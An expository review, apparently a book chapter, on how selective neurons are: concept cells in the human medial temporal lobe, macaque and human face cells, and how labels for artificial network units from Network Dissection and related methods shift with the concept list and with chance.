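One cell's silence gives only a weak limit, but researchers record from many cells. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate a, the fraction of stimuli that drive a cell. They assumed that a cell either responds or does not, that pictures and cells are statistically independent, and that all the cells share the same a. Before looking at the data, they treated every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. (With all-or-nothing responses, this a is the same as the Treves–Rolls measure in the previous section.)

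If one cell sees S pictures, the probability that it responds to s of them is

P(s | a) = C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways of choosing s pictures out of S. Averaged over all values of a, every count from 0 to S is equally likely, so P(s) = 1/(S + 1). Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of a for that cell:

f(a | s) = (S + 1) C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

For a cell that was silent on 100 pictures, this puts 95% of the probability below 2.9%, almost the same as the simple limit above. For a cell that responded to one of the 100, the most probable value is 1%.

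Each of these curves uses data from only one cell, but if several cells are all silent on the same hundred pictures, a is probably much lower than any one cell's curve suggests. Waydo and colleagues therefore worked out the joint probability of the number of cells in a session that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that drove any cell. They used Bayes' rule to turn those counts into one curve per session. The average of the 34 curves had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. When they lowered the response threshold from five standard deviations to three, the mean rose to 1.2%. They concluded that a is most likely between 0.2% and 1%.

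By one estimate, an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. A cell that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to roughly 50 to 150 objects, so it would be very selective but far from a grandmother cell. At the same rate, a typical picture would activate about five million cells.

Waydo and colleagues thought the true fraction could well be lower, because the pictures were familiar and because electrodes miss many neurons that stay silent throughout a session. They also considered that the estimate could be too low, since some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raised the estimate to 0.9%.

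The assumption that all cells share one value of a is harder to defend. If every cell had an a of 0.54%, a typical session of 42 units and 88 pictures should produce about 16 responsive units, each responding to 1.3 pictures. The actual average was about 8 responsive units, which between them responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues were satisfied with the model's overall fit, but this mismatch suggests that a few cells produce a large share of the responses.

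### Two kinds of cell

Magyar and Collins dropped the assumption that every unit responds to the same fraction of pictures. They used newer screening data from Mormann and colleagues, with 1,194 hippocampal units and an average of 97 pictures per session. They first fitted a single population, in which every unit responds to 0.26% of pictures, and then a mixture of two populations. In the best mixture, 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% respond to 0.1%. The table compares the recorded counts with the counts each fit implies for 97 pictures.

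| Pictures that drove the unit | Units recorded | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| Four or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The single-population model predicts twice as many one-picture units as the researchers found, and almost none of the units that responded to three or more pictures. The model with two populations fits the data well. It also fits better than a version in which the second population never responds, so most of the quiet cells probably do respond to something.

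The single estimate of 50 to 150 objects therefore splits into two very different estimates. For a person who recognizes 10,000 objects, a unit in the small group would respond to about 260 of them and a unit in the large group to about 10. After Magyar and Collins allowed for units that contain two neurons, the estimate for the large group fell to 0.06%, or six objects in 10,000.

With these fitted values, we can estimate which group a unit belongs to from its number of responses. A hippocampal unit that responded to exactly one picture has about an 87% chance of belonging to the quiet majority. A unit that responded to two has about an 80% chance of belonging to the broader minority. That minority makes up only 6% of all units but nearly 40% of the responsive ones, which laboratories follow up and publish.

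The mixture is an approximation that fits well in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. The data also cannot separate groups with similar response rates. Magyar and Collins suggest that the division into two groups may depend on the kind of stimulus, since a cell that rarely responds to famous people might respond to many tunes.

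They also think that 10,000 to 30,000 is far too low a count of what a brain stores, because it leaves out individual memories. If the total is a million, 0.06% is 600. That need not mean that each cell represents 600 concepts, because one picture can bring several to mind. Magyar and Collins write the relation as

fraction of stimuli = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

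A cell that represents a single episode of a television series might fire whenever an actor from that episode appears. The figure of 600 could therefore mean that each cell represents 600 concepts and one concept is active at a time, that each cell represents one concept and 600 concepts are active at a time, or anything in between. Response counts alone are not enough to tell which.

### Does the cell follow the person or the face?

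Concept-cell researchers think these neurons represent the meaning of a stimulus and discard most of its visual detail. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) tested this by presenting three photographs of each person, along with the person's written and spoken name, 30 times each. Of the 450 units recorded in six patients, 35 responded. When a unit responded to two photographs of the same person, the strength of its response differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. In the visual areas that send input to the medial temporal lobe, responses usually vary with details such as the angle of a face.

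The lack of grading is good evidence that the responses are close to all-or-nothing, but it does not show that the neuron represents only that person. Rey and colleagues compared these results with earlier recordings in which pictures of *different* people or things had activated the same neuron. Response strength differed in 14% of those pairs, which was not significantly different from 20%. A neuron that responds to both Bill and Hillary Clinton will therefore often respond about equally to each. In the new recordings, 7 of the 35 units responded to more than one person.

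Earlier work had found that people who activate the same neuron are often associated with one another, as the Clintons are. Rey and colleagues estimated that a neuron has about a 4% chance of also responding to a second, closely associated identity, compared with less than 1% for an unrelated one. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern, in which the people who activate the same neuron look alike. They recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients over four experiments. In the main experiment, patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 sufficiently active neurons, 155 were selective for identity, and 102 of those responded to more than one celebrity.

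Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognize faces, and used the network's activations to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred celebrities were in a single region of the map. A wider search found 417 neurons tuned to a region of the map, and about three-quarters of them were not selective for any identity.

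To test whether these neurons responded to appearance, the researchers showed patients 144 faces of strangers. Some of the new faces fell inside the regions of 26 neurons, and those neurons fired more to faces inside their region than to faces outside it, although the effect was small (Cohen's d was 0.18). In another experiment, 61 of 658 neurons were tuned to a region of computer-generated faces. Patients had no memories of these people, so shared associations are unlikely to explain the responses.

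Patients tended to rate celebrities who look alike as conceptually related too (the average correlation was 0.40), so it is hard to tell whether a neuron follows appearance or association. When Cao and colleagues classified 62 of the neurons that responded to several people, 16 followed appearance only, 6 followed association only, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. The selection rule was also fairly lenient. A neuron's responses had to differ between identities at the 5% significance level, which about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would do by chance, and its response to a preferred identity had to be two standard deviations above the average. The 155 identity neurons therefore probably include some false positives, and they may not be the same kind of cell that Quian Quiroga and colleagues selected with their criterion.

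The best evidence for concept cells comes from names. A written or spoken name has no facial features, so a region of face space cannot explain why a cell responds to it. In the 2020 experiment, 28% of the people who activated a unit did so through their photographs, written name and spoken name. Cao and colleagues, who include two researchers known for work on concept cells, do not dispute that such cells exist, but suggest that region cells are an earlier stage. Region cells that responded to several celebrities began firing after about 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 for neurons that followed associations and 438 for neurons that responded to only one person. This order fits their proposal, but it does not show that the early cells provide input to the later ones.

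Names and strangers' faces would help show whether an individual neuron is a region cell or a concept cell, but more celebrity photographs would help little. A region cell should respond to a stranger who looks like the celebrities it responds to, and a concept cell should respond to those celebrities' names.

### The same cells in another task

A concept cell should also respond to its concept whatever the person is doing or thinking about. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with pairs of stories about the same person or place. While patients learned the stories, 97% of the responsive neurons responded the same way to both stories in a pair, and during recall all of them did. Quian Quiroga, in *evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans*, proposes that this independence from context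 may underlie abstract thinking.

*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) varied the task more directly. Sixteen patients compared pairs of pictures after reading one of five questions, such as which thing was bigger or which picture was brighter. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between the pictures, and 524 of those showed no significant overall effect of the question. One responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, including one that responded to a train when the question was about brightness.

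This supports the view that most picture-selective cells keep their preferences, with two qualifications. Bausch and colleagues used a strict significance level of 0.001, so they may have missed weaker effects of the question in some of the 524. They also chose pictures that had evoked responses in an earlier screening, which favours cells that respond in more than one task.

A cell's responses can change more when the task changes more. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) followed 1,173 neurons in five patients from a picture-memory task to a video game about finding treasure chests on a virtual beach. Some neurons responded when a picture or object appeared in either task. Others responded to pictures in the first task, but in the game their firing depended on whether the patient was heading for the first,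 second, third or fourth chest. Most of these were not concept cells, since the test for a picture response required only that a neuron's firing change when pictures appeared. Still, a cell's behaviour in one task can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The 3% limit therefore applies only to the task in which the cell was silent. In a screening session, that task is usually deciding whether a picture contains a person.

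## Are face cells still face cells when other pictures are shown?

Concept cells get much of their input from visual areas that contain face cells, which are neurons in the inferotemporal cortex that fire more to faces than to other things. In macaques, many face cells sit together in *face patches* a few millimetres wide, which researchers locate with fMRI before inserting electrodes. The human brain has similar regions, the best known being the fusiform face area (FFA).

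One account is that face cells are *domain-specific*, meaning specialized for faces, and that the brain analyses an image's features in detail only after it has classified the image as a face. This fits the findings that people recognize a nose or a pair of eyes more easily within a whole upright face than in isolation, and that face cells are very sensitive to facial geometry. The rival account is that face cells are *domain-general*, meaning they process every image in the same way. Each cell would add up visual properties that any object can have, and faces happen to have many of those properties. In support of this, artificial networks trained to classify many kinds of objects predict the responses of inferotemporal cells quite well, including those in face patches.

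Both accounts predict that face cells prefer faces, but they differ on how the cells respond to other images. The usual experiments provide little evidence about this because researchers who find a face cell mostly then test it with more faces.

### Non-face pictures that drive face cells

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues analysed how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to the non-face objects varied by degrees, and their pattern predicted how strongly the cell preferred faces. If the cells ignored anything that failed a face test, the differences between a cell's responses to, say, a teapot and a shoe would be noise, and we would not expect them to predict its preference for faces. The features of a deep network trained on general objects accounted for the relationship,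 but colour and simple shape did not.

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from 371 sites in eight macaques while showing them 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face, as with the man in the moon. Each was paired with an ordinary picture of the same kind of object. Sites that strongly preferred real faces (a face d′ above 1) also preferred the illusory ones, with an average d′ of 0.30 in the central inferotemporal cortex and 0.53 further forward.

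These sites do not seem to detect what people see as a face, because human ratings of how easily one could see a face in a picture explained about 0% of the variation in the central sites' responses and about 2% in the anterior ones. Sharma and colleagues then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. Among people who said they never mentally put the pieces back, shuffling reduced the difference in ratings between illusory faces and ordinary objects to 15% of its original size. Neurons in the central region kept 37% of their selectivity, and those in the anterior region kept 57%. When the monkeys saw only the quarters that had contained the "eyes", selectivity was still 75 to 78% of the original. Seen alone, such a quarter might show only a hole in a leather belt, and people hardly see a face in it.

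A model fitted only to a site's responses to pictures with neither real nor illusory faces also predicted the site's preference for illusory faces. Predicted and observed preferences correlated at 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. This is good evidence for general tuning, although it compares monkey neurons with human ratings, and we don't know how face-like objects such as belts look to macaques.

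Recordings from people suggest a narrower preference. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports data from 2,695 electrode contacts in the visual cortex of 44 patients. At 753 contacts, responses to human faces differed from responses to other objects, but only 162 of these contacts also distinguished face-like objects from other objects. Some of the remaining 591 may have responded to face-like objects too weakly to reach the statistical threshold. Even so, strong responses to illusory faces don't seem typical of human face-selective sites.

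#### Pictures evolved for one neuron

None of those objects drove face cells as strongly as a real face does, so someone could still call them face cells and treat their responses to the objects as weak false alarms. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for non-face pictures that drove face cells as strongly as faces do. Their algorithm, XDream, needs no model of the neuron. It shows a monkey pictures from an image generator, measures one neuron's response to each, and uses the responses to choose the next set of pictures.

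The resulting pictures were as effective as photographs of faces at exciting face neurons. One neuron fired at 26 spikes a second above its background rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved pictures. For ordinary objects it fired at 4 spikes a second below background. Bardon and colleagues then asked people what they saw in the pictures. The table gives the answers to two of the questions, whether a picture contained a face and how face-like it was on a scale of 1 to 5.

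| Picture | Answered that it contained a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Pictures evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Pictures evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator can't produce realistic photographs, but the second row shows that people still recognized faces rendered in its style. The style alone therefore doesn't explain why they seldom saw faces in the evolved pictures. In an open-ended test, the most common descriptions of the pictures evolved for face neurons were "monkey", "dog" and "art".

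Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that go along with faces, rather than to the category itself. Their test is strict, since a neuron for the category must respond to nothing else. Any detector that works from visual features can be fooled, and searching for pictures that increase its response is a good way to find ones that fool it. The evolved pictures show that the neurons don't respond only to faces and that their responses don't follow the human concept of a face. Finding faces may still be the neurons' function. Among natural pictures, the more face-like people found an image, the more the face neurons tended to fire (the average correlation was 0.44).

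#### An object where a face should be

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found a different kind of exception. They first showed two macaques isolated pictures, as is usual, and neurons in the middle face patch responded several times as strongly to faces as to bodies. They then showed the macaques large scenes, moving each one so that different parts fell on the small region of the visual field that the neurons respond to.

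The neurons responded to heads hidden behind a box or under a paper bag. To find out whether the body was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues pasted the same non-face object into a scene twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. In both monkeys, the object above the body produced the larger response. Adding a body to a real face did not change the response, perhaps because it was already at its maximum. Headless bodies, even sideways or upside down, also produced a response as long as the missing head would have been in the right spot.

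Neither the plain label nor the feature account explains this result well, because the part of the picture at the centre of the neuron's region has no facial features. "A face is probably here" would describe the responses better than "face" or "round with dark spots". The researchers suggest that a lifetime of seeing faces on top of bodies trains the neurons to respond this way. Earlier experiments had included bodies in the contrast set but found that they had little effect, because the bodies were placed where the face would normally go.

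### Screening three million photographs

Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) searched for counterexamples on a much larger scale in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* and found none. They studied three human regions: the FFA, the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to scenes, and the extrastriate body area, which responds most to bodies. Their criterion was that the pictures that drive a region most strongly should all belong to its category, so a single non-face among the FFA's top pictures would seriously challenge its label as a face region.

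Nobody can lie in a scanner long enough to see millions of pictures, so the researchers built a model to predict each region's response. Four people spent about ten hours each in the scanner and saw each of 185 varied photographs at least 20 times. The researchers ran the same photographs through ResNet-50, an artificial network for recognizing objects, and used regression to find the weighted sum of its features that best matched each region's average response. On photographs left out of the fit, the predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.82. Professors who had published extensively on these regions made slightly worse predictions, at 0.77.

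The team then ran 3,450,194 photographs from three public collections through the models. The 5,000 photographs with the highest predicted response for each region all clearly belonged to its category, as did 200 more picked at intervals from the top 100,000. One of the collections consisted entirely of faces, which makes finding faces at the top of the list weaker evidence, but when the team removed that collection, the FFA model's top 5,000 pictures all still contained faces.

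To check that the method could reject a label, they applied it to units in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. They chose units that had passed a standard test for face selectivity by responding more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects. The screen then predicted which pictures would activate those units most, and 85% of the top pictures were not faces. Both the AlexNet units and the FFA had passed the standard test, but the larger screen distinguished them.

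#### What the screen can miss

Finding no non-faces among the 200 sampled photographs only loosely limits how many there could be in the top 100,000. If we treat the 200 as a random sample, up to about 1.5% of the top 100,000, or some 1,500 pictures, could still be non-faces, by the same calculation as for silent pictures in the concept-cell experiments.

A bigger limitation is that every response in the screen is a prediction. The researchers would have scanned people viewing any counterexample the models produced, but the models produced none. If the FFA responds strongly to some kind of object that looks like nothing in the 185 photographs, the regression had no chance to learn this, and the model might rank pictures of that object low. Ratan Murty and colleagues acknowledge that such networks generalize poorly from photographs to line drawings. They also doubt that the models would correctly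 predict responses to symbols or to faces implied only by context. Arcaro and colleagues tested this last case in monkeys.

The team also used an image generator to create pictures with the highest possible predicted response, and those for the FFA were recognizable faces. This seems to conflict with the results of Bardon and colleagues, who had a similar aim but produced pictures that people seldom took for faces. The difference in species may be one reason. Another possible reason is that the FFA's response averages over a huge number of neurons. If each neuron also responds to its own peculiar set of non-face pictures, faces may be the only pictures that drive most of the neurons at once. The FFA could then be face-selective as a region even if many of its neurons are not really face cells.

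#### Food

The screen tested three labels that researchers already had, so it could not show whether the list was complete. In 2022 Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher mathematically broke down fMRI responses to thousands of photographs into a few components, without using information about what the photographs showed. As they expected, some components responded most strongly to faces, places, bodies or words, but they also found one that responded most strongly to food. In 2023 two other groups, led by Pennock and by Jain, also reported food-selective areas in the human visual cortex. Much of this work used the same public set of brain scans, so the findings are not entirely independent.

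Earlier experiments often included pictures of food but grouped them with the non-face objects, as Bardon and colleagues did with fruit. An experiment that compares faces with everything else will classify a food-preferring area as "not face-selective" without revealing its preference for food. Colour is the obvious alternative explanation for such a preference. Khosla and colleagues found that colour, shape and texture did not explain the response to food, but Pennock's group found that the food areas overlapped with areas already known to prefer colour.

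### How an axis fitted to some pictures can fail on others

The domain-general account has a mathematical form. We describe each picture by a list of numbers, f, which might come from a late layer of an image-recognition network. A cell's response r is then a weighted sum of those numbers:

r = c·f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The list of weights, c, is the cell's *preferred axis*. The cell's response rises fastest when a picture changes in this direction, and changes at right angles to it have no effect. Activity along a direction in a language model is calculated the same way. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that a single axis of this kind described each face cell's responses to faces very well.

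Researchers estimate c by linear regression, which chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. If F is a table with one row per picture and one column per property, r is the list of the cell's responses and r̄ is their average, then

c = (r − r̄) F (FᵀF)⁻¹

The answer depends on which pictures are in F. A regression can estimate a property's weight only if that property varies among the pictures. If they are all faces, they all have eyes, so the regression can't estimate what having eyes contributes.

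Curved responses can also lead researchers to report opposite preferences for the same cell, depending on which values they test. A *tuning curve* is a unit's response as a function of one varied property. Suppose a cell's tuning curve for some property x is 25 − (x − 5)², which peaks at x = 5. A researcher who tests x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 measures responses of 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24, and the best straight line through them has a slope of +6. A colleague who tests x = 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 measures 24, 21, 16, 9 and 0, for a slope of −6. Extending the first researcher's line to x = 10 would give a predicted response of 62, when the true response is 0.

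Faces occupy one corner of the space of all pictures, so this can easily happen to face cells. An axis fitted to objects may fail on faces because the cell uses a special code for faces, or because its single tuning function is curved and the straight line stops fitting somewhere between the objects and the faces.

### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of axis directly. They recorded from two face patches, ML (middle lateral) and AM (anterior medial), in three macaques while showing them 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They ran the pictures through AlexNet and reduced its 4,096 numbers per picture to the 60 combinations that captured the most variation. For each cell, they fitted one axis to its responses to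 objects and another to its responses to faces.

If a cell uses the same code for faces and objects, its face axis and object axis should point the same way. In the ML patch, the two axes were almost unrelated. Along the two most important dimensions of the picture space, the correlations between cells' face and object weights were 0.16 and −0.07. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category. The object axes of different cells pointed in similar directions, towards the part of the space that faces occupy (the standard deviation of their angles was 37°), while the directions of the face axes varied widely (82°).

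#### Testing for extrapolation failure

Mismatched axes could come from a failure to extrapolate, so Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 126 face-preferring units from AlexNet itself. These units have a single axis by construction, because the space of pictures is built from their own activity. Their face and object axes were correlated, so the method can find a common axis when there is one, despite the gap between faces and objects.

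This control addresses sparse data and features that the 60 dimensions fail to capture. It is less convincing against a curved tuning function, because the AlexNet units respond almost linearly in this space and real neurons may not. Timing provides a better argument against a fixed curve. Shi and colleagues refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows, and a cell with one fixed tuning curve of any shape should give roughly the same axis for the same faces in every window.

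From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's face axis pointed in much the same direction as its object axis. After that, the object axis stayed the same but the face axis moved away from it, often reversing along the main dimensions of the space. In ML, 62% of cells clearly reversed, so the faces that had driven them most now drove them least, at least along those dimensions. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. In AM, 57% of cells reversed, slightly later.

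Shi and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the reversal. The axis still reversed when they analysed only the half of the faces that had driven a cell best at the start, which counts against the idea that late responses to weakly effective faces merely outlasted the strong responses and looked like a reversal. When they simulated fatigue in the cells as a rise in firing threshold, the axes kept pointing the same way. A strong response was not enough to cause the change either. The 100 most effective non-face pictures produced 1.29 times the average response of the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered the change.

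#### What the later code adds

Before the switch, the cells mostly carry information about how face-like a picture is. Afterwards, they are sensitive to finer differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. The number of dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the population's responses to faces rose from 79 to 91.

To see whether this helps to tell faces apart, the researchers reconstructed faces from the neural activity and checked how well another network could identify them. Early responses gave the best results with a few cells, but later responses did better with many. A decoder trained on the early activity failed completely on the later activity, and vice versa. Interpreting a face cell's firing therefore requires knowing when it fired and whether the picture was a face. A high firing rate at 130 milliseconds could come from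 an object that looks rather like a face, or from a face that produced a weak response 40 milliseconds earlier.

This also complicates summarizing a unit's activity as one number. Shi and colleagues' first analysis averaged each cell's firing from 50 to 220 milliseconds, as many studies do. That average mixes two codes that partly cancel out, which is probably why the face axes looked so scattered in that analysis.

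#### How far both accounts were right

The domain-general account describes the first phase well. For about 50 milliseconds, the cells encode faces and objects along one shared axis. Because the axis points towards faces, cells that it describes well respond more to faces than to most objects, and their responses to objects predict how strongly they prefer faces, as Vinken and colleagues found. The domain-specific account fits the second phase, when faces get their own code. The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari, who did not take part in the study, said in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the two theories had described the same thing at different times.

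Outside the face patches, many neurons also changed axes for the pictures they preferred, although usually less consistently. If the switch occurs throughout the inferotemporal cortex, faces would be its clearest example, but the mechanism would not be special to them. The switch also does not match the human category of faces exactly. Shi and colleagues scored how strongly individual pictures triggered it. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces gave variable results, and illusory faces had a weaker effect.

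The main figures come from one session with one monkey, though sessions with the other two gave similar results. The axis analysis used only the 151 of 563 units in that animal's ML patch that preferred faces at least slightly (a peak d′ of at least 0.2) and whose responses to both faces and objects could be partly predicted by a linear axis. The switch may be less common among the other units. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who also commented for The Transmitter, doubted that the switch must mark a change from detecting faces to telling them apart. It could reflect a change in how the brain organizes the image, or in what the animal consciously sees.

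### Stimulating the face patches

Researchers test whether the brain uses the activity of face cells to see faces by passing a small electric current through a face patch and observing how perception changes. Shi and colleagues cite such experiments as support for the specialized account, because the current distorts how faces look but not how other objects look. The Transmitter reports the same effect in people.

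The macaque experiment they cite, which Moeller, Crapse and colleagues published in 2017, gave a less clear-cut result. The current strongly disturbed the monkeys' perception of faces. It had no effect on their perception of many objects, but it did affect some, including apples and cartoon houses, which have roughly the shape or layout of a face. The stimulation results therefore resemble the recordings, in that the patch matters most for faces but also plays a role for things that share some of their properties.

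Stimulation is good evidence that face patches contribute to seeing faces. But the current excites neurons near the electrode regardless of which way their axes point, so it can't show how the brain interprets an individual cell or whether perception depends on the early code or the later one. Shi suggests training macaques to report when they see a face by pointing to its features. The researchers could then show them burnt toast and test whether the switch happens when the animal sees a face in it. Doris Tsao, who led the work with Shi, predicts that it will.

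## Do labels for artificial neurons change when the concept list changes?

An experimenter can show a macaque a few thousand pictures, but an artificial network millions. Researchers can also relabel a network's units using a different concept list or set of pictures, without changing the network. Several groups have done this, and many of the labels changed.

### How Network Dissection chooses a label

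Much of this work builds on Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit responds to the same pattern at every position in a picture, which gives a rough map of its responses.

The procedure starts with a labelled image set called Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most of the pictures have labels for individual pixels. The researchers run every picture through the network and find, for each unit, the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and count the unit as active wherever the map reaches that level. They then compare the active area with the area marked for each concept, using a score called *intersection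 over union* (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where either or both are true)

The pixel counts are totals over the whole image set. A unit counts as a detector for any concept with an IoU above 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes its label.

For one unit in the image network AlexNet, the procedure chose the label "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". To see how adding a concept could change such a label, suppose the unit is active on 1,000 pixels.

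| Concept | Pixels marked | Marked pixels where the unit is active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9,000 | 400 | 400 / 9,600 = 0.04 |
| Crosswalk | 2,000 | 300 | 300 / 2,700 = 0.11 |
| Horizontal lines | 3,000 | 900 | 900 / 3,100 = 0.29 |

If the list contains only "road" and "crosswalk", the unit is labeled "crosswalk". Adding "horizontal lines" to the list changes the label to "horizontal lines". The score for "crosswalk" stays at 0.11 because IoU compares the unit with one concept at a time. A researcher using the shorter list would therefore see a score nearly three times the cut-off and no sign that a concept was missing.

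The cut-off is lenient, because a unit's active area and a concept's area of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. Low scores are partly unavoidable, though, because a unit is active on only about 0.5% of pixels. A concept that covers 5% of pixels therefore cannot score above 0.1, even if the unit is active only within that concept.

Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels of AlexNet units that had a good human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The researchers attributed this to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe most first-layer units.

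### Richer lists

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, enlarged the list by combining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied 512 units in a network trained to recognize scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts as labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

One unit's original label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same unit had an IoU of 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, badminton courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single match.

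Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Telling the two groups apart takes human judgement. For example, the pictures suggest that the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden does not label, even though the formula looks like a random assortment.

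With 1,105 concepts and three ways to connect them, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, although many are logically equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which extends only the best few formulas at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a method that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available. A label can therefore be wrong because of the search, even when the concept list allows a better one.

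In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) avoided the need for hand-labelled pictures by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well any word fits any picture. This let them change the word list without changing the pictures. They tested the method on the output units of an image classifier, where the correct label is known because each unit stands for one class. They measured how close in meaning the chosen labels were to the class names, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.47 with 10,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The method nearly always found the right label if the list contained it, but nobody has such a list for units inside a network.

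La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users add concepts after inspecting a unit. One unit's label consisted of terms such as "trade name" and "brand name", but the pictures showed shopfronts, and the concept list had no entry for "shop". Adding the missing concepts brought them into the label and raised its IoU. Users change only the list, so a suggestion that fits the unit worse than the existing label doesn't change the label.

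Free-text labels need no concept list, but they also depend on what the describer compares. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that process both pictures and text wrote three labels for each of 200 units. The models produced 390 different labels when given only the pictures that activated each unit, and 529 when also given contrasting pictures. The contrasting pictures therefore influenced the labels, though more varied labels are not necessarily more accurate. One unit responded to pictures of women in varied settings, and its labels consistently focused on women when the contrasting pictures mostly showed men. If the contrasting pictures had shown empty streets, "people" would have fitted just as well.

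### Better scores by chance

If we add concepts to a list, the best score can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall. Some of the rise may be luck. Suppose a unit's activity has nothing to do with any concept on the list, and each concept has a 1% chance of passing the cut-off anyway. If the concepts are independent, the probability that at least one of m concepts passes is

1 − 0.99ᵐ

This is 10% for ten concepts and 63% for a hundred. For 1,197 concepts, it is almost 100%.

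Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large such errors can be. The simplest case is accuracy, the share of pictures on which the unit and the concept agree (both present or both absent). If we test m concepts on n randomly drawn pictures, then with probability 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

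r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For 1,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is 0.04 for a single concept, 0.07 for 1,197 concepts and 0.12 for 12 billion formulas. The error grows slowly because m appears inside a logarithm.

Rare concepts are a bigger problem. For IoU, n is only the number of pictures in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 100 such pictures, r, the upper limit on the error, is 0.14 when testing one concept and 0.23 when testing 1,197. Typical errors are smaller, but Broden's scene labels average 38 pictures each. Network Dissection's larger pixel counts don't fully make up for having so few pictures, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

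Chance alone does not explain Mu and Andreas's sports-ground unit, since a formula that matched by luck would be unlikely to contain so many kinds of court and field. For less obvious cases, researchers can choose the label using one set of pictures and score it on another. They can also estimate how high the best score would be by chance alone. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, made this estimate for a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records with diagnoses as the concepts. They shuffled the records so that the diagnoses no longer matched the network's activity, recalculated all the scores, and used the highest scores from many shuffles as the standard for the real scores. Fewer than 1% of the neurons exceeded that standard for any diagnosis.

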